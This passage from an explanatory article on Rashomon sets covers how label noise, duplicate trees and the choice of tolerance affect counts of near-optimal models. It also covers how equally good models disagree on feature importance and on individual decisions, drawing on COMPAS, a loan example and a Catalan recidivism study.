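### Correlated features and small samples

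If two features usually take the same value, one can often replace the other in a tree with little loss of accuracy. The lender's features agree for 80 of the 100 applicants, so "A" and "B" can differ on only 20. A larger tree with four tests, each with one good substitute, has 16 versions. The COMPAS features include several obvious candidates for substitution, such as separate questions about juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and juvenile crimes in general.

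More alternatives stay in the set when a dataset is too small to show modest differences between them. Suppose the long-run default rate is 55% for applicants with only a missed payment and 45% for those with only a young account. With ten applicants in each group, five defaults in each would be unsurprising, and six trees would then qualify. If the lender instead collects 10,000 records in the same proportions, and defaults match the long-run rates exactly, rule "A" makes 2,500 errors, "B" makes 2,700, and "A and B" and "A or B" make 2,600 each. The objectives are 0.27 for "A" and 0.29 for each of the others. The threshold is 1.05 × 0.27 = 0.2835, so only "A" still qualifies.

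The mouse dataset shows the same problem in real data. It has 70 cases and 45 features, and Arslan and colleagues found at least 100 trees at a tolerance that rounds to zero. But across datasets, sample size predicts the number of trees poorly. The congressional votes data have only 435 cases and produced one tree, while the coffee house data have nearly nine times as many and produced 12 million trees.

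### From noisy outcomes to larger ratios

Outcomes such as re-offending are noisy because people with identical records can turn out differently. Researchers call this label noise, a term that also covers clerical mistakes. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy. They argue in four steps that noise leads to larger Rashomon ratios.

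**Noise makes measured performance more variable.** Suppose a model is wrong on a share L of cases, and somebody flips each label with probability ρ, which is below one half. The new error rate is

L × (1 − ρ) + (1 − L) × ρ

because the model stays wrong where it was wrong and the label did not flip, and becomes wrong where it was right and the label did flip. With L = 0.10 and ρ = 0.20, the error rate rises to 0.26. The variance of a yes/no quantity with average e is e × (1 − e), so the variance of the error rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance rises for uniform flipping, and also for noise that varies from case to case or concentrates near the boundary between the two outcomes.

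The same formula shows that noise multiplies the difference between two models' error rates by 1 − 2ρ, so a gap of five percentage points becomes three when ρ = 0.20. A model just outside a fixed additive tolerance can then move inside it. This fits an earlier theorem, which Semenova and colleagues cite, that random label noise does not shrink the true Rashomon set, which is defined by error on the whole population instead of the training data.

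**More variance means worse performance on new data.** For every model in the true Rashomon set, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error − training error ≤ (2 ÷ 3n) × log(R ÷ δ) + √((2σ² ÷ n) × log(R ÷ δ))

where n is the number of cases, R is the number of models in the true set and σ² is the largest variance of the error among them. More noise raises σ², which loosens the bound. Nobody can calculate this bound in practice, since it depends on the whole population, and a looser upper bound does not prove that the gap itself widens. Semenova and colleagues present it as insight and motivation.

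An analyst who sees a large gap between training and validation results will usually switch to simpler models, for instance by limiting tree depth. Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four datasets using CART, a standard greedy algorithm for building decision trees. As they added noise, the gap at a fixed depth widened, and cross-validation selected shallower trees.

**Simpler classes have larger ratios.** As depth increases, the total number of trees grows much faster than the number of good ones. For trees in which every path has the full length, Semenova and colleagues prove that the ratio is larger at depth d than at depth d + 1 under three conditions. First, the number of features must be below 2 to the power 2ᵈ, which means fewer than 16 at depth 2 and fewer than 256 at depth 3. Second, there must be at least d "bad" features that cannot produce a near-optimal tree by themselves.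 Third, in every near-optimal tree, each leaf must classify more cases correctly than incorrectly, by a margin of at least the tolerance times the total number of cases. For COMPAS and a tolerance of one percentage point, that margin is 70 people per leaf.

Semenova and colleagues think the conditions on leaves and bad features typically hold in practice. But the leaf condition looks demanding for noisy data, because noise pulls leaves towards an even split. The loan data violate it, since a leaf for the ten applicants with only a missed payment would be right for just five of them. The experimental support is stronger, as the ratio fell on 14 datasets when depth increased from 1 to 7, and the pattern ratio fell on six datasets as linear models gained features.

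This four-step argument explains why the share of good models is larger after an analyst switches to a simpler model class. It does not show that there are more good models, because a smaller class can have a higher share of good models but fewer of them. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) extends the argument by treating each simple function as a representative of the larger class the analyst started with. If many diverse simple functions do well, the larger class also contains many good models, with a wide range of complexity.

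Semenova and colleagues also tested directly how noise affects the number of near-optimal models. They kept the class fixed at sparse trees of depth 4, flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, and recomputed the Rashomon set for 25 random draws at each noise level. The average numbers of trees and patterns both rose with noise. Because the class was fixed, the ratios rose too, without any intervention by an analyst. They also proved that adding noise to the features increases the ratio for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients.

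They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger sets rests mostly on experiments, and their results for classification concern error counts, not other measures of loss. A set can also be large without noise. The labels in Monk2, an artificial problem about cartoon robots, follow an exact rule: a robot is positive if exactly two of its six attributes take their first value. Small trees express that rule badly, so a vast number of them are about equally wrong. A high error rate among the best small trees can therefore mean either that the outcomes are random or that the real pattern is too complicated for the permitted models, and the size of the set does not show which.

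### One function written many ways

The counts so far treat two trees as different whenever their layouts differ. Some of those trees are predictively equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every possible input, as in the loan example. To find these duplicates, McTavish and colleagues rewrite each tree as a minimal OR of ANDs, such as "(A and B) or C", and treat trees with the same rewritten form as one function.

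The counts are for the Rashomon sets of four datasets, with λ = 0.01, an additive tolerance of 0.02 and a depth limit of 3. The figures are averages over five subsets of each dataset. A trivial split is a last test whose two leaves make the same prediction.

| Dataset | All trees | Without trivial splits | Distinct functions | All trees per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 | 6.0 |
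| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 | 12.1 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 | 4.9 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 | 5.2 |

In every dataset, at least half of the trees contain trivial splits. Merging the remaining equivalent trees shrinks the sets by a further factor of 1.7 to 2.6. Counts from different papers can therefore differ just because one includes trees with trivial splits. Arslan and colleagues' program, SORTD, includes them by default, while Xin and colleagues' published algorithm skips them.

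Even after merging duplicates, three of the four sets contain more than a thousand distinct functions, so duplicates account for only part of the multiplicity on these datasets.

The same reduction may not hold for the sets of 10⁸ or 10¹² trees, because the number of ways to write a function grows quickly with depth. A tree for two conditions joined by "and" can test them in two orders, a tree for three in six, and a tree for ten in more than 3.6 million. McTavish and colleagues measured depth-3 trees, which leave little room for reordering, so sets of deeper trees may contain a much larger share of duplicates.

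Duplicates also distort averages. A function with 20 layouts gets 20 times the weight of a function with one, although nothing in the data justifies the difference. This weighting affects any random draw of trees from the set and any average of a feature's importance over it. Duplicates don't change the lowest or highest value of any quantity that depends only on predictions.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, agree that duplicates can make up a significant fraction of the set, but criticise the rewriting method. They show that its time and memory grow exponentially for some trees, and that it can misjudge equivalence unless two constraints hold, one of which may be hard to guarantee. The running time matters less at depth 3, where a tree has at most seven tests. For larger trees, they propose comparing trees in pairs. McTavish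 and colleagues (2026) credit Zantema and a co-author with a pairwise method whose running time grows with the square of the number of leaves.

### Near-duplicates from cut points

Merging equivalent trees still leaves trees that are almost identical. Such trees arise when an analyst turns a number into several yes/no questions. Xin and colleagues used a version of COMPAS that records whether a person is under 21, 23, 26 and 46. A tree that splits at 23 and an otherwise identical tree that splits at 26 can disagree only about people aged 23 to 25. They are different functions, so both count, but an overseer would probably regard them as the same explanation.

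Finer cuts produce more such pairs. The Haberman dataset records three facts about each of 306 cancer patients, and Arslan and colleagues used a version with 92 yes/no features. If a tree has three tests, and each cut can move to either of two neighbouring values, in any combination, without pushing the tree over the threshold, the set gains 26 variants of that tree.

Yes/no features can also make equivalent models look different. COMPAS has four such features for prior offences: none, one, two or three, and more than three. Everyone belongs to exactly one of these groups, so "more than three" means the same as "none of the other three". A program that treats the four features as logically independent will count these as two functions, although they give every real person the same prediction.

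Counting distinct functions is therefore still an imperfect way to measure how many different reasons the data support, because that number depends on how much the models differ in the factors they use and the decisions they produce.

### Choosing the tolerance

One way to choose ε is to compare it with sampling error. When two yes/no classifiers disagree about a case, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on D of the n cases and are equally accurate in the long run, the winner of each disagreement is like a coin toss. The standard error of the difference between their error rates is then about

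√D ÷ n

Rules "A" and "B" disagree about 20 of the lender's 100 applicants, so the difference between their error rates has a standard error of about 0.045. The lender's multiplicative tolerance of 0.05 lets the objective increase by only 0.014. Judged by the standard error, this tolerance is too strict, because it would exclude models that the data can't distinguish from the best one.

In COMPAS, if two trees disagree on a tenth of the 6,907 people, the difference between their error rates has a standard error of about 0.004. The additive tolerance of 0.02 in the duplicate counts is about five times that. If a tree's objective is 0.02 above the best tree's because of extra errors, the data give good evidence that it is worse, but if the increase comes from two extra leaves, the tree could be exactly as accurate. An analyst who cares mainly about accuracy should therefore check the error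 rates as well as the objective.

The coin-toss calculation applies to two models chosen in advance. When a tree is chosen as the best of a million, part of its training score is due to luck, which is a reason to allow a somewhat wider margin or to compare the trees on data not used in the search.

The tolerance can also be chosen relative to the gap between training error and error on new data. Rudin and colleagues would keep it well below this gap, but a result proved by Semenova and colleagues favours a larger tolerance. They show that if the tolerance is at least the gap plus a small margin, the model with the lowest training error is very likely to be among the truly near-best models. A small tolerance suits someone who wants every model in the set to be a safe replacement for the best one, while an auditor who wants to avoid overlooking a good alternative has reason to choose a larger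 one.

The previous section gave the tolerance at which a set is sure to contain the new best tree after somebody removes K of the n cases. Xin and colleagues also prove a version for near-best trees. To contain every tree that would then be within ε′ of the new best, the set needs a tolerance of at least

ε′ + (2 + ε′) × K ÷ (n × best objective)

For ε′ = 0.02, a best objective of 0.28 and the removal of 1% of the cases, this comes to about 0.09.

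SORTD lets users request a fixed number of trees instead of guessing a tolerance, but how far those trees can be from the optimum then depends on the dataset. The best million trees include some with an objective 13% above the optimum on SPECT and 58% above it on the hypothyroid data. Researchers who request a fixed number should report the tolerance it implies and check whether their conclusions hold at half and at twice that tolerance.

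## How far equally good models disagree about which factors matter

Explanations from equally good models can conflict in two ways. Two models may rely on different factors across the whole population, or they may rely on different factors for a decision about one person. Models that rely on the same factors across the population may still rely on different ones for an individual.

### Measuring how much a model relies on a factor

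Permutation importance measures reliance by shuffling. An analyst shuffles one factor's values among the cases and leaves everything else alone. The factor keeps its usual mix of values but no longer carries any information about the outcome. If the model's error rises, the model was relying on that factor. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici express this as a ratio:

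model reliance = error with the factor shuffled ÷ ordinary error

A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the error doubles. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest ratio across the Rashomon set. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model relies substantially on the factor. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model relies on it much.

In the loan example, half of the applicants have a missed payment (A). After A is shuffled, rule "A" predicts default for a random half of the applicants and is wrong about half the time, so its error rises from 0.26 to 0.50. Rule "B" does not use A, so its error stays at 0.26. Rule "A and B" predicts default for a random half of the 50 applicants with B, which produces 25 errors, and misses the 13 defaulters without B, for a total of 38 errors.

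| Rule | Error with A shuffled | Reliance on A | Reliance on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| A and B | 0.38 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| A or B | 0.38 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

Model class reliance therefore ranges from 1.00 to 1.92 for each factor. Either factor can be irrelevant or decisive, depending on which equally accurate rule the lender picks.

The two ranges do not show that rules relying less on A rely more on B, or that no good rule ignores both. The definition also lets an analyst shuffle a group of factors together. Shuffling A and B as a pair raises the error of all four rules to 0.50, so every rule in the set has a reliance of 1.92 on the pair. The 100 records show that the lender needs at least one of the two factors, but not which one. A variable importance cloud, which *CASHomon Sets* (2026) uses to compare sets of models, shows the trade-off between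 A and B because it records the importance of every factor in every model.

Published figures are comparable only if the researchers used the same version of the measure. Xin and colleagues add the leaf penalty to both the numerator and denominator of the ratio, which lowers the reliance of rule "A" from 1.92 to 0.52 ÷ 0.28 = 1.86. Other researchers subtract instead of dividing, so rule "A" scores 0.24 and zero means no reliance. A conditional version shuffles A only among applicants with the same value of B, to isolate what A adds to B. The error of rule "A" then rises only to about 0.36, a ratio of 1.37.

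A ratio can also fall below 1, for instance if a model treats a factor as raising the risk when it actually lowers it. *CASHomon Sets* reports such harmful reliance for one task, where shuffling some factors improved the predictions of some trees that TreeFARMS had found. Those trees were near-optimal by error count and number of leaves, but they did worse than a constant prediction on the Brier score, which grades predicted probabilities.

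### What the ranges look like for readable trees

TreeFARMS lists every near-optimal tree, so Xin and colleagues could compute the exact range of each factor's importance by measuring it in every tree. They used λ = 0.01 and a multiplicative tolerance of 0.05.

On the bar coupon data, the two features whose importance ranges had by far the highest lower and upper ends were whether the driver goes to bars one to three times a month and whether the driver goes four to eight times. Xin and colleagues conclude that these are the most important features in every good tree. This is unsurprising, since people who already go to bars are more likely to accept a coupon for one. The two matching features for coffee house visits were also the most important on the coffee house data.

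On COMPAS, the features about prior offences generally had importance ranges with high upper ends, so some good trees rely on them heavily. Xin and colleagues do not claim that every good tree needs any particular one of them. A likely reason is that any one of the four yes/no features about priors can be derived from the other three. A low lower end for "more than three priors" would therefore not show that a good tree can ignore criminal history. Testing that would require shuffling all four features together.

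How much good models disagree depends on the task and on how the analyst divides facts into features. They differ widely on Monk2, the artificial robot problem. Xin and colleagues kept the best tree for each combination of features and found many different features at the top of the trees, although "holding a sword" and "is smiling" were common. The ten best trees overall also had diverse structures. The true rule treats all six attributes alike, so a small tree has to leave some out, and little in the data indicates which.

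When a set is too large to measure in full, an analyst can estimate the ranges from a random sample of trees. In Xin and colleagues' tests, a quarter of the trees was usually enough, and 1% or 5% often came close. The estimated range can be too narrow if the sample misses an extreme tree.

Arslan and colleagues measured how far the single best tree misrepresents the rest. They ranked factors by how much the objectives of the best trees worsened when each factor was unavailable. For each of 20 resampled versions of each dataset, they made three rankings, using the best tree alone, the best 100 and the best 10,000. The table compares the first two rankings with the third using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders.

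| Dataset | Best tree against 10,000 | Best 100 against 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | −0.22 | 0.64 |
| Anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Bar coupons | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Breast cancer | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Car evaluation | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 |

On the bank and anneal data, the best tree's ranking was almost useless as a guide to the larger set. A hundred trees were a much better guide, with a tau of at least 0.7 on 17 datasets. These rankings can underrate a factor, because removing it does no harm if another can replace it. The lender can delete either A or B and still score 0.28 with a rule that uses the other, so this test would rate both factors as unimportant.

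Model class reliance can also help estimate the limits of how much a secret model relies on particular factors. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici trained flexible models to predict people's COMPAS scores, and computed how much any accurate imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This is better evidence than ProPublica's single linear imitation because it covers a whole class of imitations. It still assumes that at least one accurate model in the class relies on those factors as much as COMPAS does. The imitations were kernel models, which are not readable rules.

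### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

A range computed from one dataset may change substantially when the data change slightly. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) started with 124 cases from Monk 3, another artificial robot problem, and drew 500 random samples of 124 cases from them, with repeats allowed. The number of near-optimal trees varied from ten to more than ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of one factor, measured by subtraction, ran from −0.1 to 0.33, so at least one good tree gained nothing from it. In another, it ran from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good tree needed it. Two analysts with slightly different samples could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the factor, even if both examined the entire Rashomon set.

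Their remedy is to combine the resamples. For each one, they compute the whole Rashomon set and the importance of the factor in every model. For any value k, the Rashomon Importance Distribution is then

RID(k) = average over resamples of (models with importance of at most k ÷ all models in that resample's set)

In the original loan data, one of the six trees ignores A, so A has zero importance in one sixth of the trees. Suppose that in a resample, seven of the ten applicants with only A default, but three of the ten with only B do, while the two large groups stay the same. The tree for "A" then makes 22 errors and scores 0.24, and no other tree is within the threshold of 0.252. The share of trees in which A has zero importance is now zero, and the average over these two datasets is one twelfth. Each dataset has the same weight in this average, whether its set contains ten trees or ten thousand.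 But within a dataset every tree counts once, so equivalent trees still distort the average.

To estimate RID(k) within t of its true value with probability 1 − δ, an analyst needs at least

ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2t²)

resamples. For t = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 738. This covers only the error from stopping after a limited number of resamples. It does not make up for an original dataset that was small or unrepresentative.

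Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four artificial problems where they knew which factors mattered. It separated relevant factors from irrelevant ones, but so did four other methods. In a harder test, they checked whether an interval computed from one dataset would contain the true importance in new datasets. Their intervals did so 95% of the time, whereas each rival method almost always failed for at least one factor.

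Donnelly and colleagues then applied the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells from two donors, using sparse decision trees to predict whether a cell had a high or low level of HIV RNA. The gene LINC00486, which nobody had previously linked to HIV, ranked highest, with 78.4% of its importance distribution above zero. The ordinary range included zero in 96.2% of the resamples. They present this as a failing of the ranges and write that their own method provides "strong evidence that LINC00486 is necessary for good models".

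If a range includes zero, at least one good tree loses no accuracy when the gene's values are shuffled. That happened in nearly every resample, so "necessary" is the wrong word for the gene. Good trees often use it but can almost always do without it. The distribution can help a laboratory choose which gene to study next, since such experiments cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor. The lower end of the range is more informative for someone who wants to know whether a model had to rely on a factor.

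The method's guarantee also assumes that models which match the true process in accuracy will match it in the importance they give each factor. This assumption fails when factors are interchangeable. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which two perfectly correlated factors produce a Rashomon set of two models, one for each factor. If the outcome really depends on the first factor, both models have exactly the right error rate, but one of them relies on the second factor. Resampling cannot fix this, because the two factors remain perfectly correlated in every resample.

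### Factors that nobody recorded

A factor can look important only because the dataset lacks a better one. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the FICO credit data. When the trees could use only the percentage of an applicant's accounts with a balance, that factor seemed important in every near-optimal tree. As the researchers added other factors, the range of its importance across near-optimal trees came to include zero. The external risk estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies, remained important in every near-optimal tree. But the dataset lacks information such as income, which might make that score redundant too.

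UNIVERSE allows for unrecorded factors by widening the Rashomon set. Suppose the lender never recorded who had a job, and default follows rule A among people with jobs and rule B among everyone else. Each rule uses only recorded factors, but makes extra mistakes when applied to all applicants. If the analyst can put an upper limit on the error of both rules, both must be in the set of all models with error below that limit. The range of a recorded factor's importance across this wider set, plus margins for sampling error and for differences between the two groups, should cover its importance in the true model, which also depends on employment.

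On the FICO data, the best tree had an error rate of 0.29. Raising the error limit to 0.32 admitted a tree that did not depend on the external risk estimate. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other, more interpretable features could easily replace this estimate. Their analysis does not identify a replacement, so it shows only that the data cannot rule this out. It also shows that a small change in the error limit can overturn a claim like "every good tree needs this factor", as an increase of three percentage points did here.

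The researchers also tested UNIVERSE on four partly artificial datasets, where its ranges contained the true importance more often than the target of 80%. In those tests they supplied the correct error limit and difference between groups, which real analysts have to guess.

### Explanations of models that people cannot read

The importance studies discussed so far mostly concern readable trees. A larger body of work compares explanations of complicated models, which need a separate program to explain them. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a survey of 80 papers, lists eight studies in which near-optimal models received conflicting importance scores. These conflicts are harder to interpret because they may come from the models or from the program explaining them.

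*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) compares explanations across several datasets, models and explanation methods. Even when models with different starting points were trained to give identical outputs on the dataset, their explanations disagreed substantially. The amount of disagreement depended on the models' tuning and the measure of agreement.

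In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict what a car will do in a traffic scene, such as steer left or stop. Their data consisted of 2,131 scenes in which people had labelled the objects relevant to the driver. They trained 100 boosted-tree models, each of which adds up the outputs of many small trees, and 116 graph neural networks. All 100 boosted models and 32 of the networks performed within 5% of the best of their kind. They call the boosted models interpretable, but they explained both kinds with SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the input factors.

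The boosted models mostly agreed on which few factors mattered most, with agreement scores of 0.6 to 0.9, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much less about the full order of the 42 factors, averaging 0.32 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The networks averaged 0.07, close to the roughly 0.03 expected from 32 random rankings, so two networks that predicted equally well ranked the factors in almost unrelated orders.

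When the researchers counted only correct predictions, the averages rose to 0.40 and 0.14. They suggest that the boosted models reason more consistently when they are right. For the networks, the rise may be partly an artefact, because W is higher by chance when fewer models are compared and is automatically 1 when only one model is right. The networks' scores on correct predictions varied widely and reached 1.00 in some scenes.

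The disagreement can be much smaller on simple tasks. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models of six kinds on each of two datasets, Californian house prices (8 factors) and wine quality (11 factors). They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. Under SHAP, only 10–12% of pairs of models had different top factors for the same case. Under LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it, the figure was 3% for houses and below 1% for wine.

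They also checked whether the remaining disagreements were real. If two models rely on different factors, each should react more strongly than the other to a change in its own top factor. Where there were enough disagreeing pairs to measure, between 66% and 76% of them failed this test. Many of the apparent differences therefore came from the explanation method. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) want to use explanations to tell similar models apart, but in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* they also warn that the result varies with the explanation method.

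Rule models that people read directly do not have this problem, because each model is its own explanation. We therefore cannot use the figures for networks and boosted trees to estimate how much explanations differ among readable trees, since those figures could be too high or too low.

### One refusal, several reasons

In the loan example, every model in the lender's Rashomon set refuses an applicant with both a missed payment and a young account, but for different reasons.

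SHAP is one way to compare them. It starts from the rule's average prediction across all applicants, counting "default" as 1 and "repay" as 0. It then reveals the applicant's two factors one at a time, in both possible orders, and credits each factor with its average effect on the prediction. Under "A and B", for example, the average prediction is 0.4. Revealing the missed payment first raises the prediction by 0.1, to 0.5. Revealing it second raises the prediction by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. SHAP therefore credits the missed payment with 0.3, the average of the two increases.

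| Rule | Credit to the missed payment | Credit to the young account |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A or B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last two rules, "A and B" and "A or B", rely on each factor equally across the population, with a ratio of 1.46 in every case, so a summary of overall importance would not distinguish them. But under "A and B" the applicant was refused because both problems were present, while under "A or B" either problem would have been enough.

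A lender would more likely read the reason from the applicant's path through the tree. In two of the six trees, the path ends at the missed payment, so that is the only reason. In two others, it ends at the young account, so that is the only reason. In the two trees for "A and B", the path includes both reasons. The two trees for "A or B" yield different reasons, although they are predictively equivalent.

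The choice of tree also affects whether advice to the applicant stays valid. Ganesh and colleagues cite several studies in which a change that would reverse one model's decision often fails to reverse another's. Suppose the lender uses "A" and tells the applicant to clear the missed payment. If the applicant does so but the lender has meanwhile switched to "B" or "A or B", the lender will still refuse the application.

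## How often equally good models decide the same case differently

The choice between equally good models can change a decision as well as the reason for it, as it does for the 20 loan applicants who have exactly one of the two problems. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of how common these conflicting decisions are.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

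Both measures compare other good models with a baseline, the model somebody would normally deploy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one other good model would change. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that any single good model would change.

Suppose the lender's baseline is rule "A".

| Other good rule | Applicants it decides differently from "A" |
|---|---|
| B | all 20 with exactly one feature |
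| A and B | the 10 with only A |
| A or B | the 10 with only B |

For each of the 20 applicants with only one feature, at least one rule changes the decision, so ambiguity is 20%. Rule "B" changes all 20 decisions, so discrepancy is also 20%. Without "B", ambiguity would stay at 20%, because the other two rules each change the decision for a different ten applicants. Discrepancy would fall to 10%, because neither rule changes more than ten decisions.

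Ambiguity is the relevant measure for an applicant who wants to know whether the choice of model decided their case. A lender considering switching models would find discrepancy more useful, because it measures how many decisions could change.

### The limit on disagreement

Every disagreement between two yes/no classifiers requires an error by one or the other, which gives

share of cases on which they disagree ≤ first error rate + second error rate

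If the baseline's error rate is R and the other models may exceed it by at most ε, discrepancy cannot be higher than 2R + ε. The exact figure depends on how many errors the two models share:

disagreement = first error rate + second error rate − 2 × share of cases both get wrong

Rules A and B are each wrong about 26% of applicants, so they could disagree on up to 52%. They disagree on only 20%, because both are wrong about the same 16 people.

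If every model in a set is wrong about at most 5% of cases, no two of them can disagree on more than 10%, whether the set contains ten models or 10¹². This limit is much looser when outcomes are noisy. Good trees for COMPAS are wrong about roughly a third of people, so two of them could in principle disagree about two thirds. The huge number of good trees for COMPAS doesn't show whether any two actually disagree that much.

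The limit applies to pairs of models, and ambiguity can exceed it. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people in four equal groups and four linear classifiers, each wrong about a different group. Every classifier has an error rate of 25%, and any two disagree on 50% of people, which is the limit. But each person is in a group that one classifier gets wrong, so ambiguity is 100%.

A set can also grow without adding much disagreement. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses sets of trees to choose which cases people should label next. In its tests on three small datasets, loosening the tolerance added many more trees than distinct patterns of predictions. Once enough cases were labelled, all the remaining trees made the same predictions.

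### The first measurements

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight datasets about re-offending and failure to appear in court in the United States. They used linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. To compute ambiguity, they searched, for each person, for the most accurate classifier that reversed the baseline's prediction. They counted the person as affected if that classifier's error rate was within the tolerance. To compute discrepancy, they searched the near-optimal classifiers for the one that agreed least with the baseline.

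With a tolerance of one percentage point of error, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets. For predicting rearrest in the COMPAS data, where the baseline had an error rate of 32.7%, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Discrepancy could have been as high as about 66%, so even the classifier that disagreed most with the baseline still shared most of its errors.

They also tried a method that needs less computation, training 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties and comparing the good ones. This gave an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. They conclude that such a search can detect conflicting predictions but cannot show that there are none.

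The share of people with conflicting predictions also depends on how the analyst prepares the data. In *Data as a Lever* (2025), changing the method for filling in missing values moved the measured share from 14% to 24%.

### Measurements on decision trees

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) used TreeFARMS to measure ambiguity on COMPAS, with λ = 0.01 and an additive tolerance of 0.05. The resulting set contained more than two million trees, and ambiguity was about 52%.

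This figure needs care because the tolerance admits trees that are clearly less accurate than the best one, and a person counts as affected even if only one tree among two million predicts differently from the rest. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore also use a conflict ratio, which is the share of models that make the minority prediction for a person. It runs from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the loan example, three of the six trees predict default for someone with only a missed payment and three predict repayment, so the conflict ratio is 0.5. Duplicate trees can distort this ratio but do not affect ambiguity.

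They then tried to reproduce the result by retraining, varying the trees' settings and training each tree on a different random sample of the data. Just 500 good trees gave an ambiguity of about 48%. Retraining is a poor way to list a Rashomon set, as Xin and colleagues showed, but here it found most of the people about whom good models disagree. The varied training data probably explains part of the contrast with the 1,100 regressions. In other experiments by Frohnapfel and colleagues, pools of trees trained on a single fixed sample missed many conflicts.

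### A study of prisons in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, reach a more reassuring conclusion. They studied RisCanvi, a system that has supported decisions about inmates in Catalonia since 2009. With researchers from the Catalan Department of Justice, they turned the legal definition of recidivism into a program that labels past cases. A person counts as a recidivist if they commit a crime within five years of release and return to prison to serve a sentence for it. The dataset covers 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, with 43 features for each. Recidivism followed 39% of the releases.

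Singh and Castillo's models are scoring systems, which give whole-number points for each feature and predict recidivism when the total passes a threshold. These are readable but are not rule models. Points could not be negative, so progress in rehabilitation could never raise someone's score. Starting from ten random seeds, a solver searched for models whose training loss was within one percentage point of the starting model's and whose error rates were similar across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The search produced 78 models, which Singh and Castillo compared on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

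They measured how often two models drawn at random from the pool agree about a person. Their Proposition 1 gives the lowest possible average:

average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] ÷ [K(K − 1) ÷ 2]

Here K is the number of models, μ is K times their average error rate, and δ is the fractional part of μ. To derive this, suppose r of the K models are wrong about a person and the other K − r are right. Then r × (K − r) pairs disagree. The error rates fix the average of r at μ, and total disagreement is highest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people.

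For the lender's four rules, K = 4, μ = 1.04 and δ = 0.04, so average agreement must be at least 49%. It is actually 87%. All four rules agree about 80 applicants, and two of the six pairs of rules agree about each of the other 20. The errors are very unevenly spread, since all four rules are wrong about the same 16 applicants and none is wrong about another 64.

The guarantee barely changes as the number of models grows. At an average error rate of 35%, it is about 54% for 78 models and just under 55% for a trillion.

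In the Catalan pool, measured agreement was 91%. The models' weights varied widely, but the models mostly made errors on the same people. Singh and Castillo conclude that the severity of predictive multiplicity depends on how much the models' predictions overlap, and that many distinct models can exist without much disagreement. Agreement also stayed well above the guaranteed minimum in smaller random pools and at tolerances of up to five percentage points.

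However, the 91% is an average over pairs of models. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people. For the other 30% or so, at least one model differed from the others, and this level of ambiguity is well within the range that Marx and colleagues found. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

The true ambiguity could also be higher, because the 78 models are only the ones the solver found. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that their results do not show whether some other good model could reverse a particular person's prediction. They also suggest that the requirements on points and group error rates may have increased agreement by ruling out other models. Their finding about overlap is well supported for these 78 models, but it does not establish that few inmates' predictions depend on the choice of model. For inmates whose predictions do depend on it, Singh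 and Castillo propose using the lowest score any model gives.

### Who the affected people are

A model can reverse its prediction for a group while adding few or no errors if the group's outcomes are evenly split. In the loan data, reversing the prediction for the 40 applicants with both features would add 32 − 8 = 24 errors, far more than the tolerance allows. Reversing it for the ten with only a missed payment adds none. Reversing the prediction for a very small group also adds few errors, even if all its members had the same outcome. But the model must be able to single the group out, and in a sparse tree that may require another leaf.

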